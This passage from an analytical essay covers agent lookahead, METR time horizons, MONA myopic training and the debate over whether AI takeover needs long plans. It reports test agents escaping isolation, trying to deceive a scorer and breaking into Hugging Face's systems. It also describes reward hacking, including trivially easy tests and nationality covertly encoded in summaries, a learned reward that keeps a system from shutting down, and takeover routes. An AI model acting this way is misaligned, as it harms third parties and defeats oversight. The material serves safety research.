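where R is the largest reward available in one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 31 steps, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss ten of these rewards. With a lookahead of nine steps, it can still miss three. The designer only has to put each reward one step beyond the agent's view. A value estimate at the end of the lookahead could fix this, just as a terminal cost does for a controller.

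### What FLARE adds

Wang and colleagues propose FLARE, a receding-horizon planner built around a language model. At each step, the model suggests up to eight actions. The planner then runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each, using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. The model scores whole simulated paths by comparing them with one another, and the planner credits each score to the actions along that path. It takes the action with the highest average score and then plans again.

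The researchers tested it on three sets of questions, with four language models and two existing agent designs. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

FLARE scored about 11 or 12 points higher than the single-step agent on each set. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o without FLARE in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth. FLARE chose a trap at the first step 18 percent of the time and recovered from 30 percent of its first errors. When it failed, it was more likely than the other agents to loop or stop too early.

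These gains are large, but the tasks are short for a paper about long horizons. Wang and colleagues say that WebQSP questions mainly take one or two links and CWQ questions typically two to four. A planner that searches three steps ahead can therefore often reach the answer in its first search, with little need to estimate what lies beyond it.

### A trained policy that does about as well

The paper's own data include a test of whether training can replace search. ALFWorld is a simulated household, described in text, where an agent has to find and move objects. Some mistakes there can't be undone. Wang and colleagues compared several agents on 200 tasks:

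- ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded on 61.3 percent.
- ReAct with a tree search that committed to a full plan reached 73.5 percent.
- A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reasons before it acts but has no added search, reached 77.4 percent.
- ReAct with FLARE reached 77.8 percent.

The last two differ by less than one task in 200. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's weights, and they say this policy has partial lookahead. They still conclude that coherent long-horizon behavior requires explicit planning mechanisms. Their result supports the narrower claim that an agent without suitable training benefits from added search. This fits the result for the chess network trained on Stockfish's scores, which also played well without search.

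The advantage of replanning over committing to a full plan is also uncertain, because a difference of about nine tasks in 200 could be chance.

### When simulation stops helping

In the graph tests, the planner could look up where each link led, but an agent on the web usually has to guess what the next page will contain. A wrong guess makes every later step of the simulation unreliable.

A simple model shows how this limits useful lookahead. Suppose an agent must choose between two links, and the difference between them only becomes visible n clicks later. It predicts each page correctly with probability 0.9. If every prediction is right, it picks the better link, and if any is wrong, its choice is no better than a coin toss. It then chooses correctly with probability

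0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ.

That is 86 percent for a difference three clicks away and 67 percent for one ten clicks away. If the agent could instead trust a first impression that is right 75 percent of the time, simulating would be better for differences up to six clicks away and worse from seven. If its predictions were only 80 percent accurate, simulating would be better only up to three clicks.

On real websites, unlike in Wang and colleagues' graphs, an agent can wrongly predict what an action will do. Some wrong predictions don't matter, and an agent that replans after every click can correct others. But an action such as sending a message or placing an order may be impossible to undo, so replanning helps least where a mistake does the most harm. Because the graphs remove prediction errors, they can't show how many steps ahead a web agent should look. FLARE also scores paths differently from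 the two-step lookahead agent, so its advantage can't be attributed to the third step.

### Tasks that take people many hours

Step-by-step agents can complete some long tasks, which suggests they are less brittle in general than in the graph tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) put it at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

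Suppose a task of that length takes an agent 300 actions. If no mistake could be repaired, the agent would have to get 99.8 percent of its actions right to succeed half the time. At 99 percent, it would succeed only 5 percent of the time. These agents probably also recover from many of their mistakes, which is fairly easy in software because a failed test shows that something is wrong and the agent can restore the old version of a file. The models also differ, as those in the graph tests all date from 2024.

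However, an agent can have a long time horizon without planning far ahead. It could finish a 16-hour task by fixing one failed test after another, relying on the tests for much of the foresight, and its time horizon would be the same as if it had followed a detailed plan it wrote at the start.

METR attaches several warnings to its figures. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. In a progress report, METR (2026) cites its finding that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, would not be accepted into the actual project. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

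The update includes longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. If these agents get their foresight from training on outcomes, that foresight should be weakest on these tasks.

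The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show much shorter tasks and slower growth. He mainly criticizes forecasts that extend the trend, and he uses little data from Anthropic. Still, his argument is a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of work in any office job.

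### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

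OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a target program by using one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises can't be solved that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through shared software. Roughly 700 of them later joined the attack.

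Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the exercises. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

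| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

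### A plan, or one opening after another?

Some agents planned ahead. One with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent whose budget was running out, divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might give the others useful information. An agent that scored only its own next step would be unlikely to do this unless it had already given up on its task, as several had.

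But these plans were about deceiving the scorer and did not at first include the attack on Hugging Face. On July 9, an agent noticed a restricted dataset on the site and suggested that others look for a way in. The next day, another agent found working login details. Early on July 11, the same agent gained access to data it was not supposed to see, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. That afternoon, a third agent got deeper into the company's systems, and others followed.

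The main coordinator of the earlier projects did not lead this attack. It sent some assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercises, and seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and mostly hoped to find something interesting. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators also thought the agents' efforts to get past security checks looked short-sighted, because agents tended to deal with a check only when it blocked their next move.

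The record is therefore consistent with the agents taking openings as they appeared, to pursue a goal they already had. It shows no advance plan to take over Hugging Face's systems. But the agents weren't purely opportunistic, since they went looking for the login details after one agent had asked for them.

Whether it counts as drift depends on the date. On July 8, no agent is known to have had Hugging Face in mind. By the afternoon of July 11, hundreds were explicitly trying to gain more access, and coordinators were assigning them parts of the work. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or login details in general. These are useful for many goals, so they count as power in the sense used here. This resembles Turner's prediction that AI systems may seek power outside any larger plan, although these agents did have a larger aim, but only a vague idea of how more access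 would serve it.

Much of the continuity came from the message board. Agents came and went, but a discovery one posted stayed available to the others, so each could start from the strongest position any had reached, and none needed to foresee the whole route. The test conditions also helped by giving many agents an impossible task, a lot of time and a shared reason to cheat.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They warn that it may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why so many joined in so quickly.

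## MONA, a training method that shortens the agent's horizon

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens early actions that lead to later rewards, so an agent can learn to plan ahead without being programmed to, including by setting up something harmful. Myopic training instead rewards each action only for its immediate score, so later rewards don't strengthen earlier actions. Some AI safety researchers hope that an agent trained this way would have no reason to prepare anything its developers would dislike.

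### Ngo's objection and the replies

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, because a useful immediate score has to reflect an action's long-term effects. Suppose the score is the action's optimal value, meaning its reward plus the optimal value of the state it leads to. At one corner, the woman with the errands can turn left for one point and nothing afterward, or turn right for nothing now and three points on the next block. Ordinary training gives her 1 for turning left, or 0 and then 3 for turning right. Myopic training on optimal values immediately gives her 1 for left or 3 for right. Turning right is best under both methods, and in an unfamiliar town she has to predict what comes after the turn to know that.

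The conversion also works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be any immediate score for taking action a in state s, and let α be the discount factor. An ordinary agent with the reward

R = M(s, a) − α × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

then has M as its optimal value for every action. In the example, without discounting, turning right earns 3 − 3 = 0 and the next block earns 3, which are the original rewards. For every myopic training setup there is therefore an ordinary one with the same best behavior.

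The Leela chess network described earlier supports Ngo's point, because it learned to represent future moves even though training scored its outputs on one position at a time.

Other researchers accepted that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, but still defended it. They argued that someone has to predict which actions will turn out well, and that myopic training gives this job to the overseer, the person or system that scores the actions. Training then favors a plan only if the overseer expects it to help.

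They also argued that small errors do less harm in this type of score than in an ordinary reward, where a small mistake can make a terrible long-term strategy score highest. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the lap. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo answered that an overseer who can train a capable agent has to forecast outcomes anyway. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the forecast is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the overseer may be persuaded by it. A forecast too vague to include it is probably also too vague to judge other detailed plans, such as which bolts a rocket will need months later.

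The same argument applies to power. An overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries would also approve of getting tools, money or access, because these help to collect berries. One participant doubted that this would produce a dangerous strategy, since many separate judgments would all have to favor it. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't separate, because each one depends on the same forecast about berries.

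### Immediate reward plus a forecast

In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe and test a version of myopic training called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps.

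In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose the action a₁ in state s₁ that maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + expected total of [ α r(s₂, a₂) + α² r(s₃, a₃) + … ].

Under MONA, it pushes the agent to maximize

r(s₁, a₁) + approval(s₁, a₁),

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

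MONA has the same form as a one-step lookahead with a value estimate. The overseer supplies the estimate during training, and the trained agent acts on what it has learned.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA produces an optimal policy for the original reward. This follows from the Bellman equation and agrees with Ngo's argument. But if the reward has a loophole, an optimal policy uses it. MONA is therefore safer than ordinary training only if the overseer's forecast leaves out the loophole or penalizes its use.

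The MONA paper also proves that if the approval is a forecast of how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. A controller that uses a crude rule's rollout as its terminal cost improves on the rule in the same way.

A step in MONA can be long. On Filan's AI safety research podcast in June 2025, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, suggested letting an agent work on a research task for an hour instead of a day and then judging its approach. The agent could plan ahead freely within that hour. Lindner recommended using the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up something its developers couldn't undo.

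### What each agent has an incentive to control

The paper's main theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and that thing affects the score the agent is maximizing. One can find these incentives by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect and looking for paths from the action to the score.

For an ordinary agent, the paths from an action to its score run through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action. No path leads from later states to the score for the current action, so training gives the agent no reason to set up those states in advance.

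A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, so an agent that picked up a long-term goal elsewhere could still pursue it. Finally, it assumes that the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If it did, later states would affect the score, and the agent would again have an incentive to influence them.

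### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for the program, each an input with its expected output, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1, with full marks for each valid, correct test. Its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed.

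An agent can exploit this by writing correct tests that are trivially easy. Lindner gave the example of a program that counts something in a list. If every test uses an empty list, a program that always returns zero passes them all.

Both training methods used the same scores, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose the rater gives easy tests 0.9 and thorough tests 1, and the program then passes all of the easy tests but only 70 percent of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests earn 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and thorough tests earn 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Under MONA, easy tests earn 0.09 and thorough tests earn 0.1, so the thorough tests score higher.

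Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Agents with ordinary training earned more of the reward they were optimizing than MONA agents did, but their programs did worse on 10 to 20 separate tests per problem that the agents never saw. Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The result depends on the rater slightly preferring thorough tests. Filan pointed out that if easy tests scored just as well, MONA would not discourage them. Lindner agreed that training would then favor neither kind, although he expected the model to write reasonable tests by default. He thought the rater probably favored thorough tests despite its instructions, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. A real overseer may well have the same preference, but this experiment doesn't show how strong it needs to be.

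Some agents also wrote programs that simply listed the expected output for each test. This exploit takes only one step, so MONA isn't designed to prevent it. To discourage it, the team penalized long programs.

A third experiment with language models was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents with ordinary training to learn to take turns winning a series of auctions at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle on it, so MONA had no exploit to prevent.

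### Blocking the camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so this exploit earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, more than any route with a single box.

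Farquhar and colleagues used dynamic programming to calculate the agent's policy exactly. They set the approval for each state to that state's value to an agent that behaves as intended. They also varied how many rewards the agent optimized before the approval took over, much like changing the walker's lookahead.

When the approval was accurate, an agent that optimized only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for agents to complete the task but too short for them to find the exploit.

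In chess, longer lookahead compensates for a poor value estimate because the reward for winning is correct. Here it does the same, but it also lets the agent find a flaw in the reward. But longer horizons don't always increase the reward an agent collects. In one constructed example, an agent that optimizes over one step collects 91 points in total, while one that optimizes over two steps collects −91.

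A short horizon doesn't rule out every long exploit. If a step that sets up an exploit also happens to score well by itself, the agent may take it and then find the rest within reach. The agent would have drifted into the exploit without planning it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is very unlikely in the real world and much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits. They argue that strategies that look good but are bad are hard to find by accident, though they did not measure how often this drift happens.

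### When real outcomes enter the approval

In a separate loan application task, ordinary training led an agent to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, while MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues then used the same task to test what happens when the approval depends on real outcomes.

The agent first summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, but comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicts it only 70 percent of the time. An agent that secretly uses nationality can therefore score higher than an honest one.

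In one version, a language model rated each summary. In the other, a model that was no longer being trained used the summary to complete the task, and the reward for its loan decision served as the approval. This rollout looks like a sensible way to find out whether a summary is useful. In both versions, training optimized only one step at a time.

The exploit came back with the rollout. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's loan decisions. Those decisions changed when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality.

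This can happen without a plan. Suppose the frozen model is slightly more likely to accept an applicant after a warm summary. Warm summaries then earn a little more approval than neutral ones for applicants whose nationality makes acceptance the correct decision, and less for the others. Training makes the agent more likely to write warm summaries for the first group and neutral ones for the second in its first step. The agent doesn't need to know why the tone matters, because the rollout already includes the tone's effect on the second step.

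This is the most direct test of drift through a value estimate. The agent optimized a single step but still learned an exploit that is rewarded only at the next step, because the score for the first step included that later reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent also predicted internally how the frozen model would react. The exploit, a secret signal about nationality, also isn't a strong position, because it raises one score without giving the agent more options.

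Farquhar and colleagues explain that a rollout removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own future self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model. In another test with a frozen decision-maker, they found that an agent under ordinary training first discovers an exploit that needs little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that needs more.

They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on real outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive option, which they expect will often be right, is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anyone. Simulating the outcome is riskier still. The riskiest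 option is to wait for the real outcome and score each action by it, which is ordinary training.

Filan said the dangerous case is when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad way it comes about. For example, an overseer might correctly expect a company set up by an AI system to be profitable without realizing that the profit will come from something shady. Lindner thought this combination would be uncommon, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

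Keeping outcomes out of the approval also means that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's value estimates as the approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

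### A reproduction with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that the designers already knew was right. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, published *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which instead used approval that a program had to learn.

| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
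| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released for neural-network agents, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The third row is a new result, for which Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict the exploit, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

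The learned-approval runs were pilots of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. The best agent failed at the task in most episodes. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything, so the zero rate of exploitation may reflect too little training. With more training, the agent could learn the intended behavior or rediscover the exploit.

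The classifiers also learned from examples that showed which behavior was the exploit. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the exploit, so even a longer run of this experiment wouldn't test the hardest case.

### Means pursued as ends

A different problem can arise if an agent treats a forecast of usefulness as a reward to collect repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this can happen when a program learns a reward from people's choices.

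In a common method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behavior and choose the better one. A program learns a reward from these choices, on the assumption that people chose the clip with more reward. But people also look at where a clip ends, and may choose one that has earned nothing yet because it leaves the agent in a promising position. The program then gives that position a high reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves, the learned reward can equal the optimal value, apart from a constant.

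The paper's main example has three states: a start, a stepping stone and a goal. The start gives no reward, the stepping stone gives −1 point per step, and the goal gives a large reward, say 20. At each step, the agent has only a 1 percent chance of leaving the start. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the start. One full cycle takes 102 steps on average. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 1 point instead of −1.

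| Strategy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays at the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible strategy under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the start is hard enough to leave.

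The same scores would be harmless if the agent used them only to choose its next state. Measured relative to the start, the optimal value is about 18.6 at the stepping stone and 19.8 at the goal, so an agent that chooses this way, like a MONA agent with perfect approval, moves on to the goal. If the agent instead adds up the scores at every step, it stays at the stepping stone, because it collects 18.6 per step there and only about 0.4 per step by going around.

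Something similar happened in an earlier study of Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem where an agent can't return to the goal often but can easily remain at a useful point on the way. Their proofs cover only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

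If a learned reward gave an agent points for having money and access to computers, which it can often hold on to, the agent could keep accumulating them with no further use in mind. Marklund and colleagues give another example, in which people want an AI system to shut itself down. The learned reward gives the system points for steps toward shutdown, so it stays on to keep earning points.

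## The dispute over whether AI takeover needs long plans

MONA removes an agent's incentive to look far ahead, which hardly reduces its performance if looking far ahead has little value. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022) that looking far ahead often has little value outside games. They expect AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but doubt that it will outmaneuver humanity with strategies too deep for people to follow.

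In their terms, an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. A goal is long-term if it takes planning comparable to a world takeover in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Maximizing a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game or picking stocks for next week is a short-term one.

This definition is based only on behavior, so it can't always distinguish a long-term plan from a series of opportunistic choices. An AI that took one opportunity after another for ten years might seem, in hindsight, to have wanted power all along. Similarly, Cicero's opportunism could look like a planned trap to the player it betrayed.

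### Why deep strategy might not pay

Barak and Edelman say that humanity loses control to AI only if someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and, in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument but reject the second, because a hostile AI strategist would have to beat people who have short-term AI of their own.

Barak and Edelman's main premise is that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, so that after ten days it has grown about a thousandfold and the forecast is useless. A forecaster with instruments a thousand times more precise would get only ten more days. After three weeks, neither forecast would be more accurate than the seasonal average. They think business and politics behave like this because they involve many people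 who are hard to predict. If so, superior intelligence would help most over short and medium time spans.

Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and men who became heads of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85 above. If processing speed were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

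These scores are weak evidence. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, and the army measured one of them. People three standard deviations above average on the ten combined would average only 0.95 standard deviations above average on the army's test, even though a higher score would have helped each of them. The data also include nobody with abilities beyond the human range. Edelman, replying on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that short-term AI tools might replace whatever a smarter chief executive would contribute.

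The remaining premises concern how developers build AI:

- Developers may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system. Edelman later said this would more likely than not be extremely hard.
- Limits on computing power and data may stop an AI from improving itself indefinitely by rewriting its code.
- Training on distant rewards is difficult. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 100 steps away 37 percent of the time, and one 1,000 steps away about once in 23,000 attempts.
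- Powerful AIs will therefore learn from short-term objectives, and a long-term goal will reliably emerge only if it is linked to those objectives.

Later developments have weakened the point about distant rewards most. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train language-model agents, including some that finish the many-hour tasks METR measures, though those tasks are still much shorter than a strategy lasting years.

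For the last premise, Barak and Edelman use the example of a language model that could write "blah" forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary text adds 3 points of prediction error per word. The first ten "blahs" add 10 points each because they are so unexpected, but each later one adds only 0.1. Over 100 words, the total error is 300 points for ordinary text and 109 for the "blahs". A model that minimized its total error over its own output would therefore write "blah" despite the high early error. GPT-3 didn't do this, because it learned to predict one word at a time in text that people had written. MONA relies on a similar separation between one step's score and the next.

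### Two companies

Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors, and the other is run entirely by AI.

An AI advisor can explain each suggestion by its effect on something people can measure, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that can't be explained this way, because its steps might not improve any measure until the firm had followed it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that take an enormous tree of moves and replies to explain. They see little evidence that such strategies work in business, and doubt that a board would follow one blindly. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, but they see no sign of such intuition in the successes of deep learning so far.

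The human-led firm works like a short-horizon agent, taking steps that improve a score its human chief executive has chosen. One critic objected that the executive would soon have little to do. A person can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much about a company the size of Amazon. If having all that information in one system leads to better decisions, the AI-led firm has an advantage. If it doesn't, and the short-term systems together already determine the best strategy, then the firm has in effect combined them into a long-term planner.

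Barak answered that a chief executive isn't redundant just because the engineers are smarter. He added that people choose leaders partly for sharing their interests, so an AI would have to overcome distrust. This is a reasonable account of who would hold the title, but a chief executive who accepts every well-explained suggestion could still hand over control of the decisions, one sensible step at a time.

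### Short-term training that stops being short

Another critic agreed that AI's advantage would probably lie in short-term work, but argued that companies could accidentally train AI to have long-term goals. Suppose a company scores an AI's code by how well it runs and what users report in the first hour. Training then rewards good code, but also code that fakes its logs or manipulates users. Weeks later, the company discovers the tampering, labels those cases as failures and trains on them. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody notices within weeks. Its score for today's work would then depend on events weeks away, and each later discovery would extend that period.

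Selection could have the same effect without any AI changing its goals. Suppose 95 of 100 systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them, while the other five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If each round of checks removes half of the tamperers, about three remain after five rounds. The five systems with long-term goals are then the majority. The critic's rough guess was a 40 percent chance of a significant tampering problem under current methods.

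Edelman replied that this would require companies to ignore the problem the critic had described. He thought even a very capable AI would struggle to hide all its tampering, and he expected the visible failures to alarm people. He also thought that companies using a badly behaved AI would suffer much of the harm themselves, unlike companies that emit carbon dioxide. But a company can respond to a visible failure by training away the symptom, and in the critic's story this training causes the trouble. Edelman's argument is strongest where companies discover tampering quickly, or refuse to train on what they discover late.

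The same critic described a second route, in which training could favor long-term goals even though it scores only short-term results. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well during training, because a low score would lead training to change its goal. Far more long-term goals than short-term ones would therefore produce good behavior in training. The critic gave this route a 25 percent chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

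Edelman called the idea speculative but plausible. He expected short-term goals to have an advantage, because an AI with the right short-term goal can improve through training over many episodes. An AI with another goal must work out in each episode that scoring well would serve that goal. He also argued that the second hypothesis requires nearly every powerful system to develop long-term goals, since otherwise people could use the systems without them. The critic accepted that the danger would be much smaller if this happened only occasionally, but noted that developers might be unable to tell which systems had long-term goals.

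### Simple plans in a chaotic world

A different objection accepts that events are hard to predict but holds that some actors still have better prospects than others. Weather varies around an average, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time. If two firms start out equal and one grows at 5 percent a year while the other grows at 7 percent, the second will be 76 percent larger after 30 years, even if neither can predict elections or recessions.

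Barak replied that simple rules best predict the steady part of such a process, and that the rest is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are also more sensitive to noise. This is a good reply to fears of an elaborate master plan, but it supports the case that an agent could drift into a strong position. "Keep what you have and take more when it's easy" is a simple rule that an agent can follow with very little lookahead. If prediction does have a ceiling, a short-sighted agent with a good rule is at less of a disadvantage against a far-sighted rival than it would be in chess.

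Small advantages in prediction can also have large effects, so the ceiling on how much further an intelligent agent can see does not limit how useful that extra foresight is. For example, someone who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than an enemy might win a battle because of it.

Another commenter thought that an AI with no advantage in long-term strategy would avoid it and use short plans in areas where it was strong, starting by hacking into computers and copying itself onto them. Barak and Edelman already expect AI to be good at hacking, but Barak thought that AI would help defenders too and that neither side would necessarily gain an advantage. In the commenter's example, the AI also recruits people, builds new technology and replaces human infrastructure. An AI that mapped out that sequence beforehand would have a long plan made of short steps. The objection is strongest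 if every step brings an immediate benefit and the AI discovers each new step only when it reaches it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked roughly this way, though they were not trying to take over.

Edelman asked why an AI without superior long-range planning would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with AI tools. If it isn't more likely, existing checks on ambitious people, such as coordination and deterrence, might work on the AI too. These checks depend on someone recognizing the AI as a contender for power, and that is harder to recognize if the AI reaches a strong position by doing its job.

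### A chance that the system never planned for

One commenter proposed a system that writes a long-term plan for a company's profits, carries out the first step, and then writes a new plan. This is receding-horizon planning with a very long lookahead, but the commenter argued that the system's own goals could all be short-term. It might only be trying to write the kind of plan a human expert would. It wouldn't plan to disempower people, since the benefits would come too late to matter to it. But if ordinary success gave it enough resources, it might find that it could disempower them, and do so.

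Edelman saw a contradiction. If the system can predict that disempowering people would be useful, he asked, why wouldn't its earlier plans already include it?

The commenter answered with a more precise example. During training, a number in the computer's memory records the system's prediction error for the current episode. Suppose the system ends up trying to make that number small, and only for the current episode. Normally the best way to do this is to write good plans, but if the system later gains enough access to take over its own computers, it can set the number directly.

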